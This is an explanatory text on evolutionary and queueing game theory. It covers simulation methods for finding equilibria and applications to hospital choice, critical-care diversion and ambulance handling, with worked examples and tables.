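The number using a strategy changes by at most one per step. Once it reaches zero it stays there, so the process eventually ends with everyone using the same strategy.

Knight and colleagues ran the process 2,000 times from each of two starting points in the two-centre example. The first strategy took over in 52 per cent of runs when one individual in four began with it, and in 30 per cent when one in 24 did. If the strategies had been equally good, it would have taken over in 25 and 4 per cent of runs. It does better because it has an advantage while it is rare and the second centre is crowded. These percentages are the chances that the first strategy eliminates the other, not estimates of the share of customers who use it in equilibrium, which is 55.6 per cent.

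In a population of 10,000, neither strategy took over within 50,000 steps, and the shares stayed close to the replicator mixture. Antal and Scheuring explain why in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. When each of two strategies has the advantage when rare, the average time until one disappears grows exponentially with population size.

### One long simulation instead of many

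The obvious way to combine these rules with a simulation is to rerun it before every change in the population. With 20,000 customers in each run, Knight and colleagues found the right mixture, but with 200 customers the shares converged to about 50 per cent each. They attribute the error to less accurate fitnesses. Part of it is probably systematic bias, because 200 customers arrive within 20 units of time and spend the first six or seven of those travelling. If each run starts with an empty system, a queue hardly has time to form at the second centre, which makes that centre look better than it is.

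Their alternative changes the population while a single simulation is running. Each time a customer leaves, the program takes these steps:

1. It records the customer's cost C and updates the fitness of the strategy s that the customer used.
2. It updates the population.
3. It assigns strategies to new arrivals according to the new shares.

The first step moves the estimated cost of the strategy a fraction α of the way towards C. In terms of fitness, the update is

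fₛ ← fₛ^(1 − α) × e^(−καC).

For example, suppose the estimated cost is 7 and the next customer's cost is 12. With α = 0.01, the new estimate is 7.05, and the fitness falls from 0.247 to 0.244. Old costs gradually lose their influence, which is appropriate because the population was different when customers incurred them.

For the second step, the replicator version uses

xₛ ← xₛ + Δt × xₛ(fₛ − φ),

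and the finite version carries out one step of the Moran process. After either update the simulation continues with the queues as they are, so there is no need to fill an empty system again.

Choosing the learning rate α involves a trade-off between noise and delay. Knight and colleagues found that the shares in the replicator version fluctuated less when α was larger, and wrote that a larger α smooths out the randomness. The formula implies the opposite for the estimates, because a larger α gives more weight to the latest customer. A more likely explanation is that the estimates respond slowly when α is small, so the shares overshoot the point of balance and then swing back.

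The method works only if the average costs exist. It would fail in Edelson and Hildebrand's game if too many customers joined, because the queue would grow without limit. In the jockeying model, the waiting limits keep the queues finite even when arrivals exceed capacity.

### The check against Naor's queue and the saving in customers

Knight and colleagues tested the replicator version on Naor's queue, where the equilibrium is known. In their example, 30 customers arrive per unit of time, the server can finish 20, and going away is as bad as waiting 1.5 units of time. Naor's formula gives a threshold of 1.5 × 20 = 30. The simulated customers chose among the even thresholds from 2 to 80, and the share using 30 rose to 1. The test is demanding because a customer who uses 28 when everyone else uses 30 loses only about 0.007 units of time on average.

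They then compared the cost of the two methods on the two-centre example with travel times. They measured how close a population was to a rest point by the largest value of |xₛ(fₛ − φ)|, the speed at which the shares are changing. The table gives the median number of simulated customers needed to reach each target:

| Target | New simulation for each fitness estimate | One long simulation | Saving |
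|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 25-fold |
| 0.005 | 875,000 | 20,000 | 44-fold |
| 0.004 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50-fold |

These targets are fairly loose. With κ = 0.2, a population meets even the strictest target when about 54 per cent of customers start at the first centre, compared with 55.6 per cent in equilibrium. The shares in the single run also keep fluctuating, so its measure never fell below about 0.000015, while the slower method's continued towards zero. The saving therefore applies to finding approximate equilibria at many different arrival rates, but not to finding a very precise one.

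The measure is zero at every rest point, including when everyone uses the same bad strategy, so a low value does not show that a simulation has found a Nash equilibrium.

### How the finite version ends in a pure state

In the example with travel times, the replicator version settled close to the mixture. The finite version, with 150 individuals, usually ended with everyone starting at the second centre. Knight and colleagues report this outcome for every learning rate up to 0.01, although they write in one figure caption that both versions reach the same equilibrium. They suggest that random fluctuations eliminated the first strategy, which could not return afterwards.

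If the strategies are equally good, one can quickly take over the population by chance. Antal and Scheuring showed that a strategy that starts with one individual and eventually takes over a population of N does so in N(N − 1) steps on average. For 150 individuals this is 22,350 steps, fewer than the 80,000 in a run of the finite version, which takes one step per customer.

However, the strategies in this example are far from equal when one is rare. When nearly everyone starts at the second centre, the few who start at the first get a server in half the time, and each is four times as likely to be copied. If the fitnesses were accurate, chance would take far longer than 80,000 steps to overcome this advantage. Chance would also be more likely to eliminate the second strategy, which has a smaller advantage when rare. It is more likely that errors or delays in the running estimates of fitness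 eliminated the first strategy. In the final state, any customer could save about seven units of time by changing strategy.

### Two centres as the arrival rate rises

Knight and colleagues used the faster method to see how behaviour changes with the arrival rate. They returned to the two centres without travel times, whose total capacity is 15. Customers had six possible strategies, which were to start at either centre and wait up to 1, 5 or 25 units at each before moving to the other. All started with equal shares. They did 100 runs of 40,000 customers at each arrival rate, and the reported shares are averages over the last 30 per cent of each run.

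| Arrival rate (λ) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | All six strategies have shares of roughly 10 to 25% |
| About 14 | The two strategies with a limit of 5 briefly lead |
| From about 17 | Starting at the first centre with a limit of 25 leads, with up to 60% |
| 32 | The two strategies with a limit of 1 have about 24% each |

At light load, part of this result agrees with theory. At λ = 10, the three strategies that start at the second centre had a combined share of about 30 per cent. The standard formula for queues with several servers gives equal waits at the two centres when 29 per cent of customers start at the second.

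The simulated division between patient and impatient customers may be the one the runs started with. In that equilibrium, only about one customer in a hundred waits longer than one unit of time, so it hardly matters whether the limit is 1, 5 or 25. Almost any mixture of limits is therefore close to an equilibrium.

The replicator formula shows how far a run can move the shares. The ratio between the shares of two strategies grows at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness. These runs had 40,000 steps of Δt = 0.001, or 40 units of replicator time. A constant fitness gap of 0.01 therefore multiplies the ratio by

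e^(40 × 0.01) = e^0.4 ≈ 1.49.

If one strategy's fitness were 0.01 higher than that of the others, its share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent with two equal starting shares, and from 16.7 to 23 per cent with six. With six, it would need about 620,000 customers to reach 99 per cent. At light load, a fitness gap of 0.01 corresponds to a difference in waiting of between 0.05 and 0.075 time units, while an average service takes two. Shares between 10 and 25 per cent are therefore to be expected even if some strategies were slightly but consistently worse than others. The close agreement between the 100 runs does not show whether such differences exist, because all the runs started from the same shares and stopped after the same number of customers.

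When customers arrive faster than the servers can handle, the wait grows until enough of them give up. A customer who gives up sooner than most will rarely be served, while one willing to wait a little longer than most will nearly always be served.

Customers do better to give up quickly when waiting longer would have a higher total cost. A customer with a limit of 1 who gets no service loses two units of time and incurs the penalty of 10, for a total cost of 12, whichever centre comes first. Giving up quickly has the same role as staying at home in Edelson and Hildebrand's game. In equilibrium, the cost of waiting should rise to about 12, and just enough customers should give up quickly to keep the rest within the capacity of 15. At λ = 32, this would be 17 in every 32 customers, or 53 per cent. The two impatient strategies had a combined share of 48 per cent in the simulation, which is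 reasonably close.

The shares at high load may not have settled either. Fitness is an exponential function of cost, so it falls by 0.12 when the cost rises from 2 to 3 but by only 0.02 when the cost rises from 11 to 12. At high load, even a strategy that was worse by a whole unit of time would lose share only slowly.

### Four floors

The largest example is a library with four floors. Students choose whether to visit the floors from the bottom up, from the top down, or in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. They wait up to either one or three units of time at each floor. Leaving without a seat carries a penalty of 5.

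| Floor | Servers | Service rate of each | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 (ground) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The total capacity is 52. Knight and colleagues first set the arrival rate at 40 and varied the other conditions:

| Condition | Strategies in use at the end |
|---|---|
| Equal starting shares | Top-down with a limit of 1, used by everyone |
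| Top-down with a limit of 1 starts at 2% | Top-down with a limit of 3 (about 60%) and 2-4-1-3 with a limit of 3 (about 40%) |
| Top floor's service rate reduced from 14 to 4 | Top-down with a limit of 1 (about two-thirds) and 2-4-1-3 with a limit of 3 (about a third) |
| Limits reduced to 0.1 and 0.3 | Top-down with a limit of 0.3 (about 60%) and 2-4-1-3 with a limit of 0.3 (about 40%) |
| Three servers on the ground floor | Bottom-up with a limit of 1 (a majority) and top-down with a limit of 3 |

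The mixtures in the table oscillated instead of settling at fixed shares. The learning rate was 0.001, so slowly updating estimates may have contributed to the swings. When the finite version started from equal shares, some of its eight runs ended with everyone going top-down with a limit of 1, some with everyone using the order 2-4-1-3 with a limit of 3, and others with mixtures. Knight and colleagues conclude that the game has several equilibria and that the starting shares determine which one the population reaches.

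They also varied the arrival rate λ from 2 to 60, again starting from equal shares. The bottom-up order was common only up to about λ = 5. The share using the top-down order with a limit of 1 then grew to about 80 per cent near λ = 35. Above the capacity of 52, that share fell sharply, and about 62 per cent used top-down with a limit of 3. Most of the rest used the order 2-4-1-3 with the same limit.

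In another sweep, Knight and colleagues kept λ at 40 and multiplied all the limits by the same factor. When the limits were a tenth of their original length or less, the strategies with the longer limit led. Top-down with the shorter limit had 43 per cent when the factor was 0.2 and nearly 98 per cent when it was 5. At a factor of 10, the strategies with the longer limit regained some of their share. They explain the change by comparing the shorter limit with the average service times, which range from 0.07 to 0.25. But a limit applies only to the wait for a server, so a student who finds a free seat can stay however short the limit is.

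### Strategies that disappear too early

The result for equal starting shares cannot be a Nash equilibrium of the model as described. If all 40 students arriving per unit of time go to the top floor first, that floor can serve only 14 of them. The queue grows until the wait is about one unit, and the other 26 move down. Floor 3 serves 20 of these after nearly another unit, and the last six move down again and find seats on floor 2. The average wait is about 1.6 units. The ground floor is empty, so a student who started there would get a seat at once.

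The sweep over waiting limits includes a more extreme case. When the limits are five times as long and nearly everyone goes top-down with the shorter limit, students wait about eight units on average while the ground floor is empty. That wait is more than the penalty of 5 for leaving without a seat.

The mixture that appeared when top-down with a limit of 1 started at 2 per cent has a similar problem. If 60 per cent of students go top-down and 40 per cent use the order 2-4-1-3, all with a limit of 3, both groups wait about three units on average, so the simulated shares are an equilibrium of the game with only these two strategies. But a student who gave up on the top floor after one unit would find a seat almost immediately on floor 3. Top-down with a limit of 1, which disappeared from the simulation, would therefore have cut that student's average wait by two-thirds.

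The most likely reason is that the program updates a strategy's fitness only when a student who used it leaves. With equal starting shares, 13 students per unit of time begin on the ground floor, which can serve four, so the bottom-up strategies do badly and their shares shrink. The ground floor then empties and starting there becomes a good choice, but few students still use those strategies, so their fitness is rarely updated. With a learning rate of 0.001, it takes about 700 students to move an estimate halfway to its new value. If a strategy has a share of 1 per cent, those 700 students are spread over 70,000 arrivals, but the runs in the sweeps lasted only 40,000.

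The same delay affects a strategy that starts at 2 per cent, so the different outcomes do not establish that the game has several equilibria. The sweeps show which strategies this procedure selects when all strategies start with equal shares. Their most convincing finding is that the longer limit becomes more common when arrivals exceed capacity, because some customers must then give up and the least patient do so first. The popularity of the top floor is much less certain. Regret tests, which compare how well each strategy does in the final population, would reveal the unused ground floor.

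Knight and colleagues designed their method so that other rules can replace replicator dynamics. Their suggestions include a rule in which customers occasionally switch to the best reply. Sandholm describes the Smith dynamic, a rule from transport research in which people compare their strategy with one picked at random from all strategies, including those nobody uses. Under this rule, the share of people using each strategy stays constant only at Nash equilibria, but people still need up-to-date costs for the unused strategies.

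Hofbauer and Sigmund modify replicator dynamics by adding a small, constant inflow of every strategy, so that none can disappear. They show that the rest points approach Nash equilibria as the inflow shrinks to zero, which proves that every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium. In the library, the inflow would mean always sending a few students to the ground floor first. Their waiting times would keep the estimate for that floor current, and more students would follow when it was empty.

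## Patients and ambulances choosing among hospitals

A patient who drives past the nearest hospital to reach a quieter one waits less but travels longer. In equilibrium, travel time plus waiting time is therefore the same at every hospital that patients from one town use, although the waits can differ.

### A hospital 15 minutes farther away

Suppose two hospitals can each treat four patients an hour, and one is 15 minutes farther away for everyone. Patients cannot see the queues. The farther hospital takes at least half an hour on average, with 15 minutes of extra travel and 15 minutes of treatment. Everyone therefore uses the nearer hospital until the arrival rate λ reaches two patients an hour, when the mean time there, 1/(4 − λ), is also half an hour.

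Above this breakpoint, let x be the number of patients an hour who choose the nearer hospital. Adding the travel time to the equal-delay condition gives

1/(4 − x) = 1/(4 − λ + x) + 1/4.

At λ = 4 this simplifies to x² + 4x − 16 = 0, so x = √20 − 2 ≈ 2.47, or 61.8 per cent of the patients. For any arrival rate from 2 up to the total capacity of 8, the solution is

x = λ/2 + √(16 + (8 − λ)²/4) − 4.

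| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Share who choose the nearer hospital | Mean time there (minutes) | Mean time at the farther hospital, without travel (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 73.9% | 34 | 19 |
| 4 | 61.8% | 39 | 24 |
| 5 | 55.4% | 49 | 34 |
| 6 | 52.1% | 68 | 53 |
| 7 | 50.4% | 128 | 113 |

The nearer hospital is 15 minutes slower in every row, but as the load rises, it takes fewer extra patients to cause that difference. Near an even split, each extra patient an hour adds about 15 minutes to a hospital's mean time when λ = 4, and about four hours when λ = 7. So at λ = 7, the nearer hospital is 15 minutes slower when it receives only 0.06 more patients an hour than the other.

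Distance and slow service have different effects at high load. A clinic next door that could treat only two patients an hour would, like the farther hospital, start receiving patients at λ = 2. But its share of patients would never exceed a third, while the farther hospital's share approaches a half.

A planner minimising total time would start sending patients to the farther hospital at λ = 1.17. At λ = 2, patients choosing for themselves still all go to the nearer hospital, and the price of anarchy is about 1.16. At λ = 4 it is about 1.05.

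### Knee operations in Wales

Real patients live at different distances from each hospital. Knight and Harper (2013), in *Selfish routing in public services*, calculated an equilibrium for knee replacements in Wales, with patients from 22 areas choosing among 14 hospitals. A patient's cost is 0.8 times the distance to the hospital plus the mean total time spent on its waiting list and in the hospital. Patients can instead give up on public treatment at a fixed cost β, perhaps by paying for a private operation.

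This is a routing game in which each hospital corresponds to a road whose delay grows with traffic, and giving up corresponds to a road with a constant delay. Knight and Harper found the equilibrium by minimising a version of Rosenthal's potential that uses integrals instead of sums, because they modelled patients as a continuous flow.

Knight and Harper took the demand from each area and the lengths of stay from hospital records for January 2008 to March 2010. They treated each hospital as a queue with one server per bed and estimated that each had between one and 14 beds for these operations. The estimates are rough because different specialties share wards. They then used a program to search for the best values of the 308 flows from areas to hospitals. The study therefore uses real demand and capacity, but it calculates patients' choices instead of observing them.

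Knight and Harper proved that, with one area and one hospital, the price of anarchy peaks at the demand where patients start to give up. The clinic from Edelson and Hildebrand's game, where staying away is as bad as an hour's wait, shows why. At λ = 3, all three patients who arrive each hour join, and each spends an hour there, for a total of three hours. A planner would admit two, who would spend half an hour each, and turn one away, which counts as another hour, for a total of two. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.5. It is 1 up to λ = 2, and beyond the peak it falls to 1.2 at λ = 6 and 1.09 at λ = 12, because most of the total then comes from people who would go untreated whether the patients or a planner decided.

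In the Welsh calculations the ratio also rises and then falls as demand grows, and Knight and Harper report that it is high at the actual level of demand. This may be because Wales is close to the point where patients start to give up, since by their figures total demand is 9.7 patients a day and the hospitals can treat 8.9.

Knight and Harper conclude that introducing choice does no harm in a system that is already inefficient. This is true only when demand far exceeds capacity. Even then, patients may fare badly, but a planner could do little better.

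Knight and Harper also found that the ratio rises with β and seems to approach a limit. For the Welsh figures, that limit should be about 11, well above the values they plotted. When β is very high, patients who get treatment wait until waiting is almost as bad as giving up, so all 9.7 patients a day bear a cost close to β. A planner could confine most of that cost to the 0.85 patients a day the hospitals cannot treat. Knight and Harper's proof that a limit exists assumes that nobody gives up once β is high enough, which is impossible when demand exceeds capacity.

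### Critical-care units that divert patients

The Welsh hospitals in this model accept every patient who arrives. In other games the hospitals are the players, and patients go where they are sent.

*Measuring the Price of Anarchy in Critical Care Unit Interactions* (Knight, Komenda and Griffiths, 2017) models two units in South Wales, one with eight beds at Nevill Hall hospital and one with 16 at the Royal Gwent. Records from 2009 to 2011 gave average arrivals of 1.50 and 2.24 patients a day, respectively. Each unit chooses a threshold, the number of occupied beds at which it starts diverting new patients to the other. The aim is to keep its own average occupancy as close as possible to a target, such as the 80 per cent that managers mentioned to the researchers.

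If one unit raises its threshold, it sends fewer patients to the other, which may then have to raise its own threshold to keep enough beds occupied. A unit's best threshold therefore never falls when the other's rises. Knight and colleagues proved in the critical-care study that this guarantees a pure equilibrium.

The results depend on what happens when both units have reached their thresholds. In the strict version of the game, neither unit then takes the patient. Knight and colleagues measured the loss by dividing the largest number of patients the units could treat by the number they treat in equilibrium. At actual demand and a target of 80 per cent, neither unit diverts anyone until it is full, and together they treat the maximum of 3.65 patients a day. With a target of 60 per cent, the ratio is 1.18. The lowest target that avoids a loss is 72 per cent.

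This loss grows with demand. For a target of 76 per cent, the ratio is 1.09 when demand is 26 per cent above its actual level and 1.33 when demand is about three times its actual level. The ratio levels off near 1.32, which is 1 divided by the target. This is because at very high demand a planner would fill nearly all the beds, while the units stop at the target, and the number of patients a unit treats is proportional to its occupied beds.

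In the soft version, each unit must take its own patients when both have reached their thresholds. With a target of 80 per cent, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Increase in demand | Threshold at Nevill Hall | Threshold at the Royal Gwent | Patients treated per day | Maximum possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 16 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 1 |
| 30% | 6 | 12 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 1.03 |
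| 50% | 4 | 0 | 4.22 | 4.48 | 1.06 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 4.42 | 4.68 | 1.06 |

Once demand pushes occupancy above the target, each unit tries to divert patients to the other, which responds by lowering its own threshold. When both thresholds are zero, both units always try to divert, so neither can, and each treats its own patients. One unit may then be full while the other has free beds. At about three times the actual demand, the ratio falls to 1.03 because both units are usually full and coordination could achieve little.

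### Ambulances sent elsewhere or kept waiting

Deo and Gurvich (2011), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion*, studied two emergency departments that each want to minimise their own waiting time. A department can ask the ambulance service to divert ambulances to its neighbour, and the service may agree if the neighbour is not also on diversion. In the "defensive equilibrium", each department sets its diversion threshold to zero, so that it is always on diversion, to avoid taking the other's ambulances. No ambulance is then diverted, and delays are significantly longer than if a planner coordinated the departments.

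The planner's best thresholds depend on arrival rates and lengths of stay, so the planner would have to revise them as demand changed. Deo and Gurvich propose letting a department divert ambulances only when it has no free beds, a simpler rule that does not require this information. The rule comes close to the planner's result and shortens the expected wait at both departments.

In Kellogg Insight's *When Hospitals Turn Away Ambulances* (2012), Gurvich says that studies found no increase in waiting times when diversion was banned, as in Massachusetts in 2009. This fits the defensive equilibrium, in which diversion requests achieve nothing, but a ban would also have little effect if diversion had been rare.

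*Modelling Hospital Strategies in City-Scale Ambulance Dispatching* (2022) simulates hospitals in Saint Petersburg that choose whether to accept or redirect patients. The ambulance service only passes on requests and replies. If every hospital refuses a patient, the nearest must take them, so universal refusal again redirects no one.

A department can also accept an ambulance but leave its patient waiting outside. British rules require emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 95 per cent of patients within four hours, counted only from when the patient enters the department. Panayides, Knight and Harper (2022), in *A game theoretic model of the behavioural gaming*, modelled the resulting incentives as a game between two departments and an ambulance service. Each department chooses the number of patients inside at which it starts making ambulances wait, and aims to get the share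 treated within the time limit as close as possible to 95 per cent.

The ambulance service knows both departments' thresholds when it divides its patients between them. It compares the departments by a weighted sum of the time ambulances spend waiting and the share of patients it cannot deliver because the parking space is full. Panayides and colleagues describe the service as minimising these problems, but their formula makes the sum equal at the two departments. Ambulances would divide this way if each crew chose for itself, whereas a planner would divide them differently.

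Panayides and colleagues calculated this division for every pair of thresholds and used replicator dynamics to find which thresholds the departments would settle on. In an example with a moderate load, both departments accepted ambulance patients until the department was full. In a second example, patients arrived at 21.2 per unit of time and the departments could treat only 12. One department had room for six patients and the other for seven, and they settled on thresholds of five and six.

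Raising ambulance arrivals from 10.7 to 24 per unit of time left these thresholds unchanged. The ratio of ambulance waiting time to the lowest achievable waiting time fell, but Panayides and colleagues warn that this was not an improvement, because the departments could not cope whatever thresholds they chose. Adding a server to each department led both to admit ambulance patients until the departments were full.

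The departments kept ambulances outside for a very small gain. Based on the paper's payoffs, the first department misses the 95 per cent goal by about 0.1 percentage points with a threshold of five, and would miss it by about 0.9 points if it admitted patients until it was full. The formula also penalises exceeding 95 per cent, so a department has no reason to do better. When Panayides and colleagues reduced the payoffs for the chosen thresholds, the departments again switched to admitting patients until full. Incentives therefore work in the model, but the researchers had to know which thresholds to penalise.

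Hospitals can shorten their queues by treating more patients, but this may attract patients from elsewhere. Sá, Siciliani and Straume (2019), in *Dynamic hospital competition under rationing by waiting times*, modelled two hospitals that choose how many patients to treat and face penalties for long waits. Making it easier for patients to choose between the hospitals lengthened the waits, because patients refilled the shorter queue sooner and a hospital gained less by treating more of them. In an earlier model without such penalties, easier choice shortened the waits because hospitals treated more patients to attract revenue.

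### How patients respond to waiting times

Sá and colleagues cite an estimate from English data that the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time is about −0.1, so a 10 per cent longer wait reduces demand for treatment by about 1 per cent. The estimate measures how waiting affects whether people seek treatment at all, and patients may be more willing to change hospitals than to go without treatment.

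van de Klundert, Cominetti and colleagues (2023), in *The interdependence between hospital choice and waiting time*, combined a survey experiment in Shanghai with a queueing model. People in the survey chose between hypothetical primary, secondary and tertiary facilities, or no visit at all. Their answers imply that an extra hour of waiting lowers the odds of choosing a facility over staying away by 21 per cent for patients who consider their illness mild, and by 9 per cent for those who consider it severe.

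| | No visit | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a mild illness | 78% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Patients with a severe illness | 0.1% | 19% | 27% | 54% |
| Mean wait | – | 26 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours |

The waits are far from equal. Patients with a severe illness would wait over ten hours longer for tertiary care than for primary care, so long queues at the large hospitals do little to deter them. These preferences come from a survey, and people may choose differently when they are ill. The model's match with the reported waits does not test the model, because van de Klundert and colleagues chose the proportion of mild cases to produce that match.

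The model is more useful for showing how queues respond to a policy. If primary and secondary facilities had doctors and equipment as good as those of tertiary hospitals, the share of severely ill patients choosing tertiary care would fall from 54 to 38 per cent. A calculation with waiting times held fixed gives 33 per cent. Tertiary queues shorten as patients leave, which draws some of them back and offsets about a quarter of the reduction.

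A campaign that halved the appeal of staying at home would cut the share of mild cases who make no visit from 78 to 54 per cent and raise the wait at tertiary hospitals from 3.5 to 4.7 hours. If waits were fixed, the share would fall to 50 per cent.

Evidence from actual visits also suggests that patients use published emergency waits to choose a hospital. In *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019) combined observations of hospitals that publish their waits with numerical experiments. They found evidence that publishing waits can reduce them by spreading patients better across the network. In their calculations, the benefit depends on how sensitive patients are to waiting and on the load of the system.

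Park, Ouyang and colleagues studied more than 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong for *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*. Urgent patients were less likely to respond to the published waits, but those who did respond minded waiting more than less urgent patients did. The researchers also warn that making more people aware of the waits could backfire if the information is out of date, because patients would all go to the department that had recently been quiet and then all switch to another.

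### Quality, urgency and habit in the two-hospital game

Models can include quality by letting patients differ in how much they value it. Suppose two hospitals are equally far away and can each treat four patients an hour, but twice as many patients choose hospital A as hospital B when the waits are equal. If patients are as sensitive to waiting as the mild cases in Shanghai, the odds of choosing A are

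2 × e^(−0.232 × (wait at A − wait at B)),

with the waits in hours, here including treatment. Solving this together with the queueing formula gives:

| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Share who choose A | Mean time at A | Mean time at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 22 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 4 | 65% | 43 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 6 | 59% | 2.1 hours | 39 minutes |
| 7 | 53% | 3.8 hours | 1.4 hours |

As the load rises, the shares again approach an even split, but the gap between the waits grows toward three hours, whereas in the example with travel it stayed at 15 minutes. At low load, patients can follow their preferences with little extra waiting. Near full capacity, A can take barely half of them, so its queue must become long enough that many who prefer A go elsewhere.

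Urgent patients need a separate group in the model, with its own values for sensitivity to waiting and harm from going untreated. Their waits may also differ, because if both hospitals interrupt other treatments for urgent cases, urgent patients wait only for one another. In the example with the farther hospital, all urgent patients would then use the nearer one as long as no more than two of them arrived per hour, however many less urgent patients were waiting.

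Baghi and Mosadegh (2026), in *Managing Shared Hospital Capacity for Medical Tourism*, simulated a department whose patients could switch doctors, abandon treatment or become emergencies. The mean wait for admission was 14.8 days, compared with 25.8 days in a version without these behaviours. Some of the reduction may come from patients leaving without treatment. They did not compare either version with observed waits.

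Many patients go where their doctor refers them or where they have always gone, whatever the wait. With one hospital 15 minutes farther away and λ = 4, in equilibrium 61.8 per cent of patients go to the nearer hospital and 38.2 per cent to the farther one. This split is still possible as long as the patients committed to each hospital don't exceed its share, because the remaining patients adjust until the total times are equal.

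Patients who always use the nearer hospital affect the outcome more as the load rises, because the equilibrium split moves closer to even. Suppose 60 per cent of patients do this. At λ = 4 the equilibrium doesn't change. At λ = 5 everyone else goes to the farther hospital, but the mean time is still an hour at the nearer one and 45 minutes at the farther one, including the extra travel. Once λ reaches 6.67, the queue at the nearer hospital grows without limit, even though the two hospitals together could treat eight patients an hour.

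## Estimating equilibria by simulation over a grid of parameters

When no formula gives the waiting times, researchers can simulate a game at many combinations of arrival and service rates, called a parameter grid, and record which equilibria appear. They usually report the results as percentages, which can mean three different things.

### Three kinds of frequency

When one commuter arrives per minute, the shuttle game has equilibria in which everyone takes the bus, everyone takes the shuttle, or each commuter takes the shuttle with probability 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, 0.6 is the share of commuters who take the shuttle, and it depends only on the rules of the game, such as the arrival rate and the number of seats.

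Suppose a program picks the starting share of commuters on the shuttle uniformly at random, then moves people towards whichever option is quicker. The 60 per cent of runs that start below 0.6 end with everyone on the bus, and the other 40 per cent end with everyone on the shuttle. None ends at the mixed equilibrium, because it is unstable. If each commuter in a large population instead picks a starting option by tossing a fair coin, the starting share is close to 0.5 and almost every run ends on the bus. The share of runs that end at each equilibrium therefore depends on the starting points as well as the game.

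The last kind of frequency is the share of grid points at which an arrangement passes an equilibrium test. "Everyone takes the shuttle" passes when the arrival rate is at least 0.6, so it passes at eight of ten evenly spaced rates from 0.2 to 2, but at five of ten from 0.1 to 1. These shares are not probabilities unless the researcher weights the grid points by how often those arrival rates occur.

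The learning rule can also affect where runs end. With two options and accurate waits, any rule that moves people towards the better option leads to the same equilibrium from the same start. With more options, different rules can lead to different equilibria from the same start. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) compares replicator dynamics with switching to the best reply. In some examples, almost no starting points lead to a given equilibrium under both rules. Changing the learning rate can have a similar effect. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which, under certain conditions, learning gradually instead of all at once enlarges the set of starting points that lead to one of the equilibria.

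The share of runs has a sampling error too. If n independent runs end at an equilibrium with frequency f, the standard error is

√(f(1 − f)/n).

If 90 out of 100 runs end the same way, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the long-run frequency is probably between about 84 and 96 per cent. Halving the error takes 400 runs. If all 100 runs end the same way, the formula gives an error of zero, but an outcome with a 3 per cent chance would be missing from about 1 in 20 batches of 100 runs. The open-routing simulation ran 100 trials at each of 120 parameter combinations, so its result at each combination has this sampling error. The formula does not apply to the share of grid points that have a given outcome, because the researcher chose the points instead of drawing them at random.

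### A procedure, worked on two clinics

A simulation study can estimate equilibria in six steps:

1. Choose a grid of arrival and service rates.
2. At each grid point, simulate the wait at every server for several splits of the customers, and discard a warm-up period.
3. Find the split at which the waits cross, or establish that one server is better at every split.
4. Simulate that split again and measure the regret, checking every alternative strategy.
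5. Repeat with new random seeds and new starting points.
6. Add grid points near breakpoints.

Two clinics that can treat four and two patients an hour make a good test, because Haviv and Roughgarden's formula gives the exact answer:

| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Exact share at the fast clinic | Mean time at both clinics in use (minutes) | Difference in mean times if the share is wrong by 0.05 (minutes) | Standard error of the fast clinic's mean time, from 10,000 patients there (minutes) |
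|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 60 | 25 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 120 | 160 | 18 |

The grid needs only two dimensions here, the ratio of the clinics' speeds and the load, because multiplying every arrival and service rate by the same number changes only the unit of time. Keeping the number of dimensions small matters because ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 combinations. Run lengths should differ across the grid, since busy queues need longer runs. *Planning Queueing Simulations* gives approximate formulas for estimating, before any data are collected, how long a run each case needs. These estimates can show that some cases are not worth including.

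A simulation that starts with empty clinics underestimates waits. The fast clinic needs on the order of 14 hours to settle at λ = 4 and 60 hours at λ = 5, by the standard result for how quickly a queue settles. Discarding the first 600 hours as a warm-up at λ = 5 removes only about 3,000 of the run's million patients. Without a warm-up, the bias is greater at the fast clinic, which is busier, so the estimated equilibrium sends too many patients there. *Queueing Simulation in Heavy Traffic* identifies this downward bias as a serious problem near capacity.

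The program can avoid a warm-up by starting empty and stopping at the end of a cycle, when the system is empty again, because nothing before that moment affects what follows. The mean wait must then be taken over all patients, not over the cycles' means. Suppose one cycle has a single patient who does not wait and another has nine who wait an hour each. The mean wait is 54 minutes, but averaging the two cycles' means gives 30.

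At λ = 4, the program might simulate shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the fast clinic. The fast clinic is quicker at 0.7 and slower at 0.8, so the equilibrium lies between them. Some splits have no steady state because they overload one of the clinics. At λ = 5, sending a share of 0.8 or more to the fast clinic overloads it, and sending it 0.6 or less overloads the slow clinic. A simulation of an overloaded clinic still produces an average wait, but that average grows with the length of the run.

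**Measuring regret.** Suppose the program estimates the share at λ = 4 as 0.80 instead of 0.75. The mean times are then 1.25 hours at the fast clinic and 0.83 hours at the slow one. A patient at the fast clinic could save 25 minutes by switching, so the estimate is far from an equilibrium even though the share is off by only 0.05.

The regret of the mixed strategy itself is only 20 minutes, because it already sends one patient in five to the slow clinic. Averaging over all patients can hide a large loss for a small group. If the estimated share were 0.71, the average regret would be just under six minutes, but the 29 per cent of patients at the slow clinic would each wait about 20 minutes longer than necessary. Comparing the waits at the clinics in use is therefore a stricter test.

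The test must also cover strategies that nobody uses, such as starting on the empty ground floor in the library simulation. For an unused clinic, this means adding the travel time and treatment time of a patient who goes there alone.

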